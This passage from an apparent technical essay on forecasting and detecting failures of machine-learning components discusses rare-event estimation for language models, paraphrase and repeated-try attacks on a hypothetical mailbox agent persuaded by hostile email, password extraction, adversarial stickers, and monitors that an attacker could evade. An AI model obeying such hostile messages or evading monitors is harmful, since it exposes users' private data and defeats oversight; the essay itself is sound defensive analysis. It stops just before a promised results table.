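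A test on 300,000 fresh signs gives the same precision with a tiny fraction of the data, as long as the network makes no mistakes on them. The test needs less data because it concerns a single network chosen before the test, while the classical bound has to hold for every network that training might have produced. The bound also requires a hundred times as many examples for each tenfold reduction in δ, because of the square root. Neither method helps if the examples come from roads that don't represent those where the network will be used.

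### Estimating failures too rare to count

Most inputs in plain testing are ones the component handles easily. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2019) uses multilevel splitting to concentrate on the difficult ones. Suppose an engineer wants to know how often random noise would change the network's label for a picture of a stop sign. The engineer generates many noisy copies and scores each by how close the network came to giving another label. The engineer then keeps the highest-scoring tenth and makes new variations on them that score at least as high as the lowest score kept. After six such rounds, the engineer has reached a region that random noise would hit with probability (1/10)⁶, or one in a million, without generating millions of pictures.

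Earlier researchers had mostly asked whether any noisy copy could fool the network, but Webb and colleagues asked how common such copies are. The distinction still matters for language models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding a failure by search does not reveal its probability. An engineer who finds a message that makes the mailbox agent forward its owner's mail knows the failure is possible, but not whether to expect it every day or once in a century.

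People use language models so heavily that even very improbable failures matter. According to *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), behaviour that developers never observed is likely to become prominent after release. If one query in a hundred million causes a failure, a test of a million queries will probably not reveal it, but ten billion queries in use will produce about a hundred failures.

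### Forecasting the worst query

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures from a test in which none occurred. A language model's output is partly random, so the same query may get a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. They therefore define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that a randomly sampled output shows the behaviour in question.

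If a tester sends the mailbox agent a thousand messages asking it to forward mail, once each, and the agent refuses them all, the tester can't tell from the refusals alone which messages came closest to succeeding, but can tell from their elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues found that the highest of these probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases, and they extrapolate from this growth.

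They first convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log *p*)

The score rises with *p*. A probability of one in a million gives −2.63, and a probability of one half gives 0.37. Next they consider the survival function *S*(ψ), the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, implies that the top end of many distributions takes one of three forms. Jones and colleagues assume the form named after Emil Gumbel, for which the logarithm of the survival function is nearly a straight line at high scores:

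log *S*(ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*

They fit *a* and *b* by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the score that one query in *n* will exceed, they set *S* to 1/*n* and solve for ψ:

ψₙ = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*

Undoing the first formula turns this score back into a probability, *p*ₙ = exp(−exp(−ψₙ)).

Suppose a team tests the mailbox agent on 1,000 messages. The worst message has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, and the tenth worst has one in a million. For simplicity, we draw the line through these two points instead of fitting all ten. The slope *a* is then −5.68 and *b* is −19.5. For 100,000 messages, log *n* is 11.5, so the forecast score is −(11.5 − 19.5)/(−5.68), or about −1.41.

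| One message in | Score ψ | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

The agent would almost certainly have refused every message in the test. But the worst of 100,000 messages is forecast to succeed about once in every 60 attempts, which is often enough for an attacker who can send it repeatedly to get through.

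Jones and colleagues call the highest elicitation probability among *n* queries the worst-query risk. They also forecast the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once. The aggregate risk can be high even if each query is very unlikely to cause a failure. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

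### How good the forecasts were

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries designed to elicit instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They put the queries to two Claude models and the corresponding base models, and computed the probability of one particular harmful answer to each query. They then made forecasts from between 100 and 1,000 of the queries and compared each forecast with the true worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

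Of the misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk. Across all the sizes tested, the share was 72%, and the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponded to a factor of about 50. These forecasts are crude by most engineering standards, but they may be accurate enough for a developer to tell whether the worst query will succeed once in ten attempts or once in a million.

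The direction of the error matters more than its size, because an underestimate gives developers false confidence. The straight-line method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time. As a baseline, Jones and colleagues fitted a bell curve to all the scores, which amounts to assuming that −log *p* is log-normally distributed. This underestimated the risk 72% of the time. The bell curve depends mostly on ordinary queries, which provide little information about the worst ones.

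In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled many complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of calculating the probability of a fixed answer. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. They also applied the method where there was no attacker, for example to forecast whether any of thousands of innocent system prompts would lead a model to choose a power-seeking answer to a multiple-choice question. Those forecast probabilities were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline.

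All these forecasts assume that the test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues guaranteed this by drawing both from one pool. They describe their adversaries as non-adaptive, meaning that the attackers don't change their queries in response to the model's behavior, and acknowledge that real attackers may. The largest deployment they simulated was at most a thousand times the size of the test. They expect the line to continue to billions of queries, but they could not check this.

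### When the forecast is too low

Two papers from 2026 build on this method, and both give reasons to be careful about which queries go into the test. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) addresses the amount of computation needed to measure elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues had mostly used the probability of one fixed sentence as a stand-in, because sampling thousands of full answers to each query took too much computation. But a model can give the same harmful instructions in many different words.

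Angell and colleagues sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which they make by adjusting its internal activity so that it refuses less. To correct for the change, they count each harmful answer *x* as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) instead of 1, where *p*(*x*) is the probability that the original model gives that answer and *q*(*x*) is the probability that the unsafe version does. If the unsafe version answers harmfully half the time, and the harmful answers have an average weight of 1/5,000, the estimate for the original model is one in 10,000. With this technique, called importance sampling, 500 samples can be enough to estimate a probability of that size. An ordinary sample of 500 answers would most likely contain no harmful answers.

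They also had another model paraphrase 309 harmful questions, 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. The wording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one question to Microsoft's Phi-4, the probability was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase, so a team that tested only the original would have underestimated the risk by a factor of about 200,000.

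Angell and colleagues could use 30% of the paraphrases to predict the worst-case risk among the other 70% quite reliably. They split the paraphrases at random, so nearly every question had versions in both groups. Their result supports forecasting for new wordings of familiar questions but provides no evidence about new kinds of question.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the straight-line forecast did poorly on new kinds of question. They applied it to real users' chatbot prompts that were marked as toxic in a collection called WildChat. The failure they measured was a reply beginning with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one of the worse cases, a forecast from 250 prompts to only 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

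Their analysis divides the forecast error into several parts. Random noise usually makes the forecast slightly too high. Curvature can make it too high or too low, depending on which way the true tail bends away from the fitted line. If the later queries include a rare and dangerous kind that the test lacks, the line describes only the common kinds and the forecast comes out too low. Jones and colleagues generated all the queries about a given substance from one set of instructions, which probably helps explain why they had fewer underestimates.

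Schwarzer and Niekum built this situation in a game where users try to extract a password from a language model. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. When they drew the test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the others, the squared error of the forecast rose from 3.08 to 13.83.

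One proposal is to train the model so that its failures are easier to forecast, which cut the squared error in the password game by a factor of about 60. But in one version without a safeguard, the forecast improved while the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. An engineer should therefore treat forecast accuracy and the level of risk as separate requirements.

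### What an average hides

Even a correct average failure rate can mislead, because it doesn't show how failures are distributed across inputs. Suppose two networks each miss one stop sign in 1,000. The first has a one-in-1,000 chance of missing any given sign. The second always reads 999 of the signs correctly and always misses the remaining one, a faded sign outside a school. Both networks get the same score when tested on the operational profile, but the second is less safe for people near the school. An attacker would also prefer the second network, since a failure that happens every time is easier to exploit.

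Repeating each test is one way to tell such networks apart. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) did this for language models, using 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

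If a model fails each question at random 3% of the time, it will get all four tries right on 89% of questions. If it always fails the same 3% of questions, it will still score 97% when all four tries must be correct. The fall to 86% therefore suggests scattered lapses more than a few tasks beyond the models' ability, as does the five models' score of 100% when one success in four was enough. An agent that handles a mailbox all day may therefore fail today on a message it handled correctly yesterday.

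These percentages are not failure rates for ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries. That makes the exam harder than a random sample of easy questions. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so an agent that reads only text might also do better than these totals.

### Waymo's driving record

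Waymo's record with driverless taxis in American cities comes close to a test on the operational profile, because the cars encounter traffic situations about as often as they occur in real driving. In comparisons published by the company, its cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

Injury crashes are common enough to count in a large fleet, but the rate of deaths is much harder to assess. If a fleet drove 300 million miles without a fatal accident, the 3/*n* rule would still put the upper limit at 10 fatal accidents per billion miles, roughly the American average that Bloomfield and Rushby give. Waymo also collected its record on particular roads and in particular conditions, and the crash rate could change if the cars moved to a city with more snow.

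Such a record provides good evidence about accidents in ordinary traffic but almost none about deliberate attacks, because hostile stickers are presumably very rare on the streets where Waymo drives. The clean test drives used to set the sticker's occurrence score have the same limitation.

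## Why a forecast does not stop an attack

A car maker could carry out all of these tests, estimate the failure rate correctly, and still sell a car that fails to recognize any stop sign with a certain sticker on it. The argument that forecasting alone does not stop attacks has three steps.

1. A forecast changes what the engineer knows and leaves the component's behaviour as it was.
2. A failure rate is an average over ordinary inputs, while an attacker looks for the worst one.
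3. An attacker can try again after a failure and can learn from the defence.

If all three steps hold, a low failure rate neither prevents an attack nor shows that an attack would be difficult.

Nobody seems to have published this argument as a limit of fault forecasting, but its steps follow from research on dependability and on attacks. Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) come closest in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, where they point out that testing gives a lower bound on failures, while security requires an upper bound. An engineer who has found 12 stickers that fool the network knows that at least 12 exist, but not whether there are more. The 3/*n* rule does give an upper bound, but only on how often the network fails on signs drawn from the operational profile. It does not bound how many stickers would work or how hard they are to find.

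### Acting on a forecast

Testing a network does not change its weights. Suppose two cars leave the factory with the same network, and engineers test only one of them, on 300,000 signs. A sticker that fools the untested car will also fool the tested one. This is why Avižienis and colleagues classify forecasting as a means of gaining confidence in a service.

However, people act on forecasts. Jones and colleagues meant theirs to inform decisions about releasing a model and to help developers patch rare failures before they occur. In the made-up figures for the stop-sign network, fog and snow account for half the missed signs, so halving the miss rate in those conditions would cut the overall rate from 1 in 1,000 to 0.75 in 1,000. Halving the miss rate in clear daylight would only cut the overall rate to 0.91 in 1,000. The maker can also withhold a network that looks too weak, which prevents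 attackers from exploiting it on the road.

In each case the protection comes from what people do with the forecast, so it depends on their having a useful way to respond. If a forecast shows that a cheap printed sticker fools every network the maker can train, the maker can either withhold the car or add protection outside the network, which is fault tolerance. Step 1 is therefore true of the forecast itself, but it is not a reason to skip forecasting.

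### The distance to the nearest error

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, calculate that a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs on one input in a billion. The failure may never occur in ordinary use, but an attacker who finds such an input can use it repeatedly.

That input may also be very close to an ordinary one. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) shows this by comparing attacks with random noise. Suppose the network labels a picture correctly. We make many copies of the picture, changing every colour value in each copy by a random amount from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation *s*. Let *m* be the share of copies that the network gets wrong. We want to know the distance from the original picture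 to the nearest picture that the network gets wrong, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their colour values.

The calculation is easiest for a linear classifier, where a flat boundary separates the pictures it gets right from those it gets wrong. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry a picture across it. However many pixels the picture has, this part follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*. If the boundary is at distance *d*, the noise crosses it with probability Φ(−*d*/*s*), where Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *t*. Setting this probability equal to *m* and solving for *d* gives

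*d* = −*s* Φ⁻¹(*m*)

Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1, *s* is 0.1 and the classifier misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.23 away.

The noise is much longer. In a picture with *n* colour values, its typical length is *s*√*n*. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, so the typical length is 0.1 × 388, or about 39. Random noise spreads this length over 150,528 directions, nearly all of which don't affect the label, but an attacker can put the whole change into the one direction that does. A change of length 0.23 spread evenly over the picture alters each colour value by about 0.0006, far too little for a person to see.

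| Share of noisy copies misread | Distance to the nearest error | Typical noise length as a multiple of that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 | 167 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.37 | 104 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.48 | 82 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.60 | 65 |

Reducing the error rate on noisy pictures from one in a hundred to one in a million makes errors ten thousand times rarer, which engineers who test on such pictures would regard as an enormous improvement. But it only doubles the length of the change an attacker needs, and that change is still about 80 times shorter than the noise.

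The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality covers boundaries of any shape, including a neural network's, which is not flat. If a classifier gets a share *m* of the noisy copies wrong, and *m* is below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −*s* Φ⁻¹(*m*) of an error. No boundary with the same error rate keeps errors further from the typical noisy copy than a flat one does.

The theorem covers the noisy copies but not the clean picture, so Ford and colleagues measured the distance from the clean picture to the nearest error in several networks. They found the noise level at which a network got 1% of the copies wrong, then searched for the nearest error. Most of the distances were close to those the formula predicts for a flat boundary. The largest deviation was in an adversarially trained network, whose errors were further away than predicted. In one example, noise with *s*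 = 0.08 made a network label 0.1% of the copies of a panda picture "miniature poodle". The formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found one at 0.024.

Ford and colleagues conclude that a network that makes errors on randomly corrupted pictures is not secure. An average error rate can therefore provide evidence about attacks, but mostly evidence that a network is vulnerable. A high error rate in noise shows that small changes to a picture can cause errors, and even when the rate is low, the changes needed are only slightly larger. The researchers also suggest measuring errors in noise as an easy check on proposed defences. They tested several defences that others had already broken, and none had reduced the error rate in noise.

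These results show that a network makes errors on pictures close to ordinary ones, but not that a vandal can produce those pictures. A vandal at a junction cannot add 0.0006 to chosen colour values inside the car's camera. They have to print a sticker that works from several distances and angles, though the sticker can change the pixels it covers by much more. Carlini and colleagues call the study of small pixel changes highly limited as a model of real threats, but consider it almost certain that a network that fails against small changes will also fail against more realistic attacks.

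### When an average is the right measure

Researchers who study attacks usually report a worst-case measure, but even that contains an average. Carlini and colleagues give a common version:

E[ max *L*(*f*(*x′*), *y*) ]

Here *L* is the loss, which measures how wrong the answer *f*(*x′*) is when the true label is *y*. The maximum is over all altered pictures *x′* within a distance ε of an ordinary picture *x*, and E is the average over ordinary pictures. An attacker who can choose the sign as well as the sticker will maximize the loss over both and pick something like the faded sign outside the school.

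The maximum is also usually too hard to compute exactly. A few hundred or a few thousand samples are enough to estimate an ordinary average, but for the maximum researchers have to run attacks and record the worst result, which a better attack may exceed. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, lists the belief that average robustness approximates worst-case safety among the field's unchecked assumptions. It cites a study by Dai and colleagues in which worst-case robustness fell below random guessing even though the averages had improved.

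Making a network more resistant to attacks can also worsen its ordinary performance. Ford and colleagues found that a network with adversarial training correctly labelled only 55% of pictures with severely altered contrast, compared with about 85% for the same kind of network without it. The result for foggy pictures was similar. A maker who trained the stop-sign network to resist stickers and did not repeat the ordinary tests could end up with a car that misses more signs in fog.

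When there is no attacker, an average may be a better measure than the worst case. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) argues this for random disturbances, such as those in nature. Perfect worst-case robustness requires a classifier to withstand every possible change to every input, which is rarely achievable. For glare, the right measure is the share of sunny approaches on which the car misses the sign.

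Engineers then have to justify the assumption that nobody will attack. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) includes a worked example that leaves adversarial attacks out of the safety case, but it requires a written argument that they are not relevant and approval from a team with expertise in safety, AI and the application. Such an argument might be easy to write for a machine that sorts bolts in a locked factory. It is somewhat plausible even for cars, since Carlini and colleagues observe that attackers may have little financial motive to harm them. It would be much harder to write for the mailbox agent, which reads email from strangers. Step 2 therefore still holds wherever engineers cannot rule out an attacker.

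### Trying again

Suppose a hostile message has one chance in 1,000 of making the mailbox agent forward its owner's mail, and each try is independent of the others. The probability that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ᵏ

If each try independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries and a 95% chance in 3,000. The second figure follows from the 3/*n* rule, by which an attacker who succeeds at rate *p* needs about 3/*p* tries for a 95% chance of success. A program can easily send 3,000 emails. Putting 3,000 stickers on a stop sign is much harder, but someone with a copy of the network can test thousands of designs on a computer and print only the best.

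Real tries are unlikely to be independent. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993), which attempts to extend reliability theory to attacks, gives reasons why the chance of success on each try may rise or fall. Attackers probably start with the methods they think most promising, so the chance falls as they work down the list. But they also learn from failure, which raises it. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker guesses passwords at random without repeating any. Each wrong guess leaves fewer to try, so if there are 1,000 possible passwords, the attacker will succeed within 1,000 guesses. The table below compares several possibilities, all with a chance of one in 1,000 on the first try.

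| After each failed try | Success within 100 tries | Success within 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| The chance stays the same | 10% | 63% |
| The attacker crosses one of 1,000 passwords off the list | 10% | 100% |
| The attacker learns, and the chance rises by 0.001 | over 99% | 100% |
| The attacker has used up the best idea, and the chance halves | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| The attacker repeats the same input, and the component always gives the same answer | 0.1% | 0.1% |

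The attacker who learns has a more than 63% chance of having succeeded by the 44th try. Repeating the same input doesn't improve an attacker's chances, because the only uncertainty is whether that input works. Littlewood and colleagues thought that learning and running out of good ideas might roughly cancel out, leaving the chance of success on each try about constant, but they regarded this as a question for experiments.

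One such experiment suggests that the chance does change. *Security intrusion process* (1997) describes how undergraduates who had agreed to attack a computer system went about it. From this and similar experiments, the paper hypothesizes that attackers go through a learning phase, in which few attacks succeed, then a standard attack phase and an innovative attack phase. If so, a success rate measured on beginners would be too low for the same people a few weeks later.

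Machine-learning components can make it easy for attackers to learn from failed attempts. If the network returns a confidence score, an attacker can alter a sticker design slightly, keep the alteration if the score for "stop" falls, and repeat. Every failed design then helps with the next one, even though the network still gives the right label. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Meyers, 2025), a doctoral thesis, reports large experiments in which attackers could often generate adversarial inputs in linear time, meaning that the computation grows only in proportion to the size of the task. Meyers concludes that attackers have a computational advantage over defenders.

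Attackers can also learn how a defence works. Many attacks use the network's gradients, which measure how a small change to each pixel would affect the answer, and some defences make the gradients useless. Carlini and colleagues explain that an attacker who knows this can recover the same information by sending inputs to the network and observing the labels. The adversarial inputs still exist, and the defence only makes them harder to find with gradients. A forecast based on gradient attacks would put the success rate near zero, which would be too low once attackers used another method. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues have this weakness because their simulated attackers did not adapt.

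The third step depends on attackers being able to try repeatedly with little effort and get useful feedback, and engineers can restrict both. If the mail system blocked a sender after ten suspicious messages and opening a new account was difficult, the attacker with a constant chance of one in 1,000 would succeed only 1% of the time. Such a block is a tolerance mechanism, however. A forecast can show that it would be worth adding, but the attacker can keep trying until it is added. The third step therefore still holds for components that strangers can query freely or copy, though the 63% figure is only an illustration.

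### Forecasting the attacker's effort

Littlewood and colleagues give another reason an ordinary failure rate does not work for security. Attackers abandon methods that keep failing and invent new ones, so attacks that nobody had imagined become more likely over time. A system under attack therefore never has the fixed operational profile that reliability testing requires.

Eleven years later, Avižienis and colleagues still saw no widely accepted basis in probability theory for evaluating security against intentional faults, though they mentioned existing attempts to model malicious faults. They saw the same gap for safety with respect to accidental development faults, a class that would include the flaws that training leaves in a network. Probabilistic evaluation is therefore difficult even without an attacker, although an attacker makes it harder.

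Littlewood and colleagues proposed to measure effort instead of time, since years without a breach may only mean that nobody attacked. Effort includes the attacker's money, time, skill and experience, and can even include the size of a bribe. If *E* is the effort that the next breach will take, the security function is

*R*(*e*) = P(*E* > *e*)

If engineers knew the probability that the system withstands an attack of effort *e*, for each *e*, they could calculate the mean effort to a breach, just as they calculate the mean time to a failure. The feasibility scores of ISO/SAE 21434 also add up kinds of effort, but produce a rating instead of a probability.

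To predict breaches per year, the owner also has to forecast how much effort attackers will make. If a breach takes 50 hours of effort on average, the success rate is constant, and attackers work 500 hours a year, the owner can expect ten breaches a year. Littlewood and colleagues prefer to forecast resistance and effort separately, because resistance to a given amount of effort is a property of the system, while the amount of effort depends on who wants to attack it.

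They left many questions open. For example, they doubted that a thousand people who each spend an hour are equivalent to one person who spends a thousand hours, and they did not know whether unlimited effort always leads to a breach. They admitted that they were far from a theory for assigning such numbers to a particular system.

Some of the same researchers tried to collect data in a pilot experiment, described in *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993). Final-year computer engineering students attacked a network of 22 workstations while other people kept using it. The students were legal users of the network and reported on their own attacks. The researchers chose students with similar expertise because they found it hard to include expertise in a single measure of effort. They mainly wanted to find out whether such experiments were feasible.

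A fuller attempt came from Ortalo, Deswarte and Kaaniche (1999), in *Experimenting with quantitative evaluation tools for monitoring operational security*, who monitored a large real system for nearly two years. They drew a privilege graph, in which each point is a set of things that a user is allowed to do, and each arrow is a way to get from one set to another, such as guessing a password. Each arrow has a success rate λ, and the probability that the attacker succeeds before spending effort *e* is

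P(*e*) = 1 − exp(−λ*e*)

The mean effort for that arrow is 1/λ. Combining the arrows gives the mean effort that an attacker needs to reach the target.

Made-up figures for the mailbox agent show how the method works. An attacker needs 10 hours on average to get a hostile message past the mail filter, then another 40 to find wording that the agent obeys. If this is the only route, the mean effort is 10 + 40 = 50 hours. Doubling the time needed to find that wording would raise the mean to 90 hours, while doubling the time needed to pass the filter would raise it only to 60, so the engineers should start with the agent.

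Suppose the attacker could also steal the owner's password, which takes 50 hours on average, and works on all open steps at once. At the start, the two rates add up to 1/10 + 1/50 = 0.12 per hour, so the first success takes 8.3 hours on average. In 83% of cases, the attacker gets past the filter first and then has two ways to finish. Their combined rate is 1/40 + 1/50 = 0.045 per hour, so finishing takes another 22.2 hours on average. The mean effort is 8.3 + 0.83 × 22.2, or about 27 hours.

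| Routes open to the attacker | Agent takes 40 hours to persuade | Agent takes 80 hours to persuade |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile message | 50 hours | 90 hours |
| Hostile message or stolen password | 27 hours | 34 hours |

With both routes open, making the agent twice as hard to persuade adds only 7 hours. An engineer who saw these figures would protect the password too. Ortalo and colleagues intended administrators to use such figures this way, to find the repair that improves security most with the least inconvenience to users.

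The absolute number of hours is less reliable. An attacker who spends the mean effort on one arrow has a 63% chance of success, the same as for 1,000 independent tries. The exponential formula is the continuous version of that calculation, so it assumes that attackers neither learn nor run out of good ideas. Ortalo and colleagues did not expect to validate their numbers directly, because real attacks were too rare. They recommended using the measure to track one system over time and considered it less useful for comparing systems.

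Meyers studies machine-learning components with survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long patients live or machine parts last. The thesis introduces a measure called the Training Rate and Survival Heuristic, which predicts how models will fail under attack so that engineers can reject a weak design early. Meyers also found that common measures of robustness are poor indicators of how a model performs against attackers in practice.

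An effort forecast still depends on the attacks used to make it. *Auto-ART* lists the assumption that a system is safe if it withstands a fixed set of attacks among the riskiest in the field, because new attacks routinely get past defences that passed earlier tests. The effort an attack takes can also drop suddenly, as it did for the sticker once someone posted a working pattern online. An effort forecast improves on an ordinary failure rate because it accounts for repeated tries and can show which repair to make first, but it can still be far too high if there is an attack that nobody has thought of.

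### Proofs that hold for every input in a set

A mathematical proof can bound the worst case without assuming anything about how inputs arrive. If engineers prove that a network gives the same label to every picture within a distance of 0.5 of one stop-sign picture, an attacker confined to those pictures cannot change the label, no matter how often or how long the attacker tries. Steps 2 and 3 both fail inside that set of pictures, and the security function *R*(*e*) stays at 1 for any effort. Some voting schemes come with a similar guarantee.

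Goodfellow and Papernot point out that engineers can prove the property around particular pictures, but cannot list every picture of a stop sign that a car will ever take. They add that the set of pictures covered around each one is small and somewhat arbitrary, because researchers choose a distance short enough for people to agree that the label should stay the same. The first system for such proofs handled networks with fewer than a dozen hidden units. A later one could handle much larger networks by assuming that only some of the units matter for each input, so its proof might not hold against an attack that used the other units. Methods have improved since 2017, but the National Academies noted that they still do not scale to large networks.

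An attacker can go far outside the set with a sticker. Suppose the sign fills the 224 by 224 pixel picture, and the sticker covers a tenth of it and changes each of the 15,053 colour values there by 0.5. This change has length 0.5 × √15,053, or about 61. A proof for changes up to length 0.5 would rule out all the distances for *s* = 0.1 in the earlier table down to an error rate of one in a million, but the sticker's change is more than 100 times that limit.

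## Detecting a bad input or output at run time

No existing proof covers stickers on a tenth of a stop sign, so engineers have to assume that the network will sometimes misread a sign altered this way. Most fault tolerance starts with error detection, in which part of the system checks for a suspicious input, internal value or output and raises an alarm. The system then reacts, for example by braking or asking a person. Delseny and colleagues describe this as surrounding an unsafe component with simple monitors, because engineers can't fully establish its safety at design time. A monitor can miss an attack or raise a false alarm.

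### Five kinds of check

A detector can compare each input with the training data and raise an alarm when the difference exceeds a threshold. In the stop-sign car, it would catch mud on the lens, and perhaps a sticker unlike anything in the training pictures. It would probably miss an attack that alters each colour value by a fraction of a per cent, because the altered picture is still very close to an ordinary one. It would also miss a genuine speed limit sign that a vandal has swapped for the stop sign. A detector for the mailbox agent could likewise miss a hostile message written in ordinary English.

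Other detectors, called activation monitors, monitor the neurons inside the network. During training, engineers record which neurons respond together, and at run time the detector raises an alarm when a new pattern appears. This can expose a picture that looks ordinary but has an unusual effect on the network. It fails if the attacker finds a picture that produces the same pattern as a real speed limit sign. A car maker that buys its network from a supplier may not have access to the neurons. Delseny and colleagues warn that input monitors and activation monitors are still research topics and that "their reliability is not guaranteed".

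The simplest check is to reject outputs with low confidence scores. If the network gives "stop" 0.5 and "speed limit 50" 0.4, the car can treat the sign as unread. This helps with glare and blur, but many networks are very confident even when they are wrong, especially on inputs far from their training data. An attacker can also look for a sticker that produces a high score for the wrong label.

A plausibility check tests whether an output is consistent with physics and with earlier outputs. A real sign grows steadily in the picture as the car approaches, stands beside the road, and keeps its label from one image to the next. Such a check would catch a sticker that fools the classifier only from certain distances, but not one that fools it during the whole approach. Delseny and colleagues add that such rules are hard to write for the tasks people give to machine learning.

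Finally, a second trained model can screen the first model's inputs and outputs. For the mailbox agent, it might check each incoming message for hidden instructions and each outgoing message for private information. Because it checks content, it can catch a message that is statistically unremarkable, but it misses any message that fools both models.

### Classifiers that may decline to answer

*Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues, 2024) measured the drawbacks of such checks in classifiers that withhold an answer when a check raises an alarm. The rest of the system can recognise a missing answer but not a wrong one, so these classifiers aim to turn wrong answers into missing ones. For example, driving software that gets no label for a sign can slow down or consult a map.

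In one experiment, classifiers sorted network traffic records into normal traffic and intrusions. Nobody attacked the classifiers themselves, but about 20% of the test records showed types of intrusion that the researchers had left out of the training data. One classifier, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, misclassified 12.33% of the records. The researchers then added an input check and a confidence check, and withheld the classifier's answer if either raised an alarm. The results per 10,000 records were as follows.

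| | Classifier alone | With both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer given | 8,767 | 7,330 |
| Wrong answer given | 1,233 | 225 |
| Right answer withheld | 0 | 1,437 |
| Wrong answer withheld | 0 | 1,008 |

The checks stopped about four in five wrong answers, but they also meant that the classifier gave no answer a quarter of the time, and only 41% of those rejections were justified.

The share of correct answers lost to these checks varied greatly from task to task. On data about faults in metro equipment, an input check cut another classifier's errors from 12.57% to 0.13%, and more than 99% of its refusals were justified. On small photographs of ten kinds of object, a pair of checks cut an image network's wrong answers from 41% to 14%, but also cut its right answers from 59% to 34%.

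Confidence thresholds were especially hard to set. On the traffic data, withholding every answer with less than 80% confidence removed 62% of one classifier's answers. It removed only 0.12% of the random forest's answers and barely changed its error rate. An engineer therefore has to set the threshold separately for each classifier.

Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2025), in a longer paper also called *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, measured how often several designs rejected inputs unlike their training data. They altered pictures in several ways, including rotation, colour changes, added noise and one simple adversarial attack. With one image network, a confidence check rejected 90% of the altered faces but only 32% of the flowers and 26% of the food. An input check rejected 99%, 83% and 86% respectively.

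These figures are encouraging for accidents such as a camera knocked out of position. They are much weaker evidence about attacks, because the researchers did not report results for the adversarial pictures separately and aimed their attack at the classifiers, not at the checks. An attacker who knew about the input check would try to evade it as well.

### Predicting a violation a few seconds ahead

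A component's wrong output doesn't always put anyone in danger. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) gives the example of a car that mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck but still keeps a safe distance. The paper's monitors therefore predict whether the whole system is about to break a safety requirement, regardless of the component's accuracy.

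One of their simulated systems was an aircraft taxiing along a runway. A network estimated from camera images how far the aircraft was from the centreline, and a controller steered accordingly. The requirement was to stay within 5 metres of the line. The researchers turned this into a safety metric:

*y* = |actual distance from the centreline| − 5

A negative *y* is safe, and a *y* of zero or more is a violation. The monitor forecasts *y* for each of the next three seconds from recent values of *y*, the network's recent outputs, and conditions such as cloud cover and time of day. The researchers chose three seconds as the minimum time a person needs to take over.

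The forecast is a probability distribution, so the monitor can act on its pessimistic end. Suppose the aircraft is 3.8 metres from the line and the median forecast for three seconds ahead is 4.4 metres, which would not trigger an alarm. If the 99.5th percentile is 5.2 metres, *y* at that percentile is +0.2, and the monitor raises an alarm.

Sharifi and colleagues compared four forecasting models. The best one gave these results at the 99.5th percentile.

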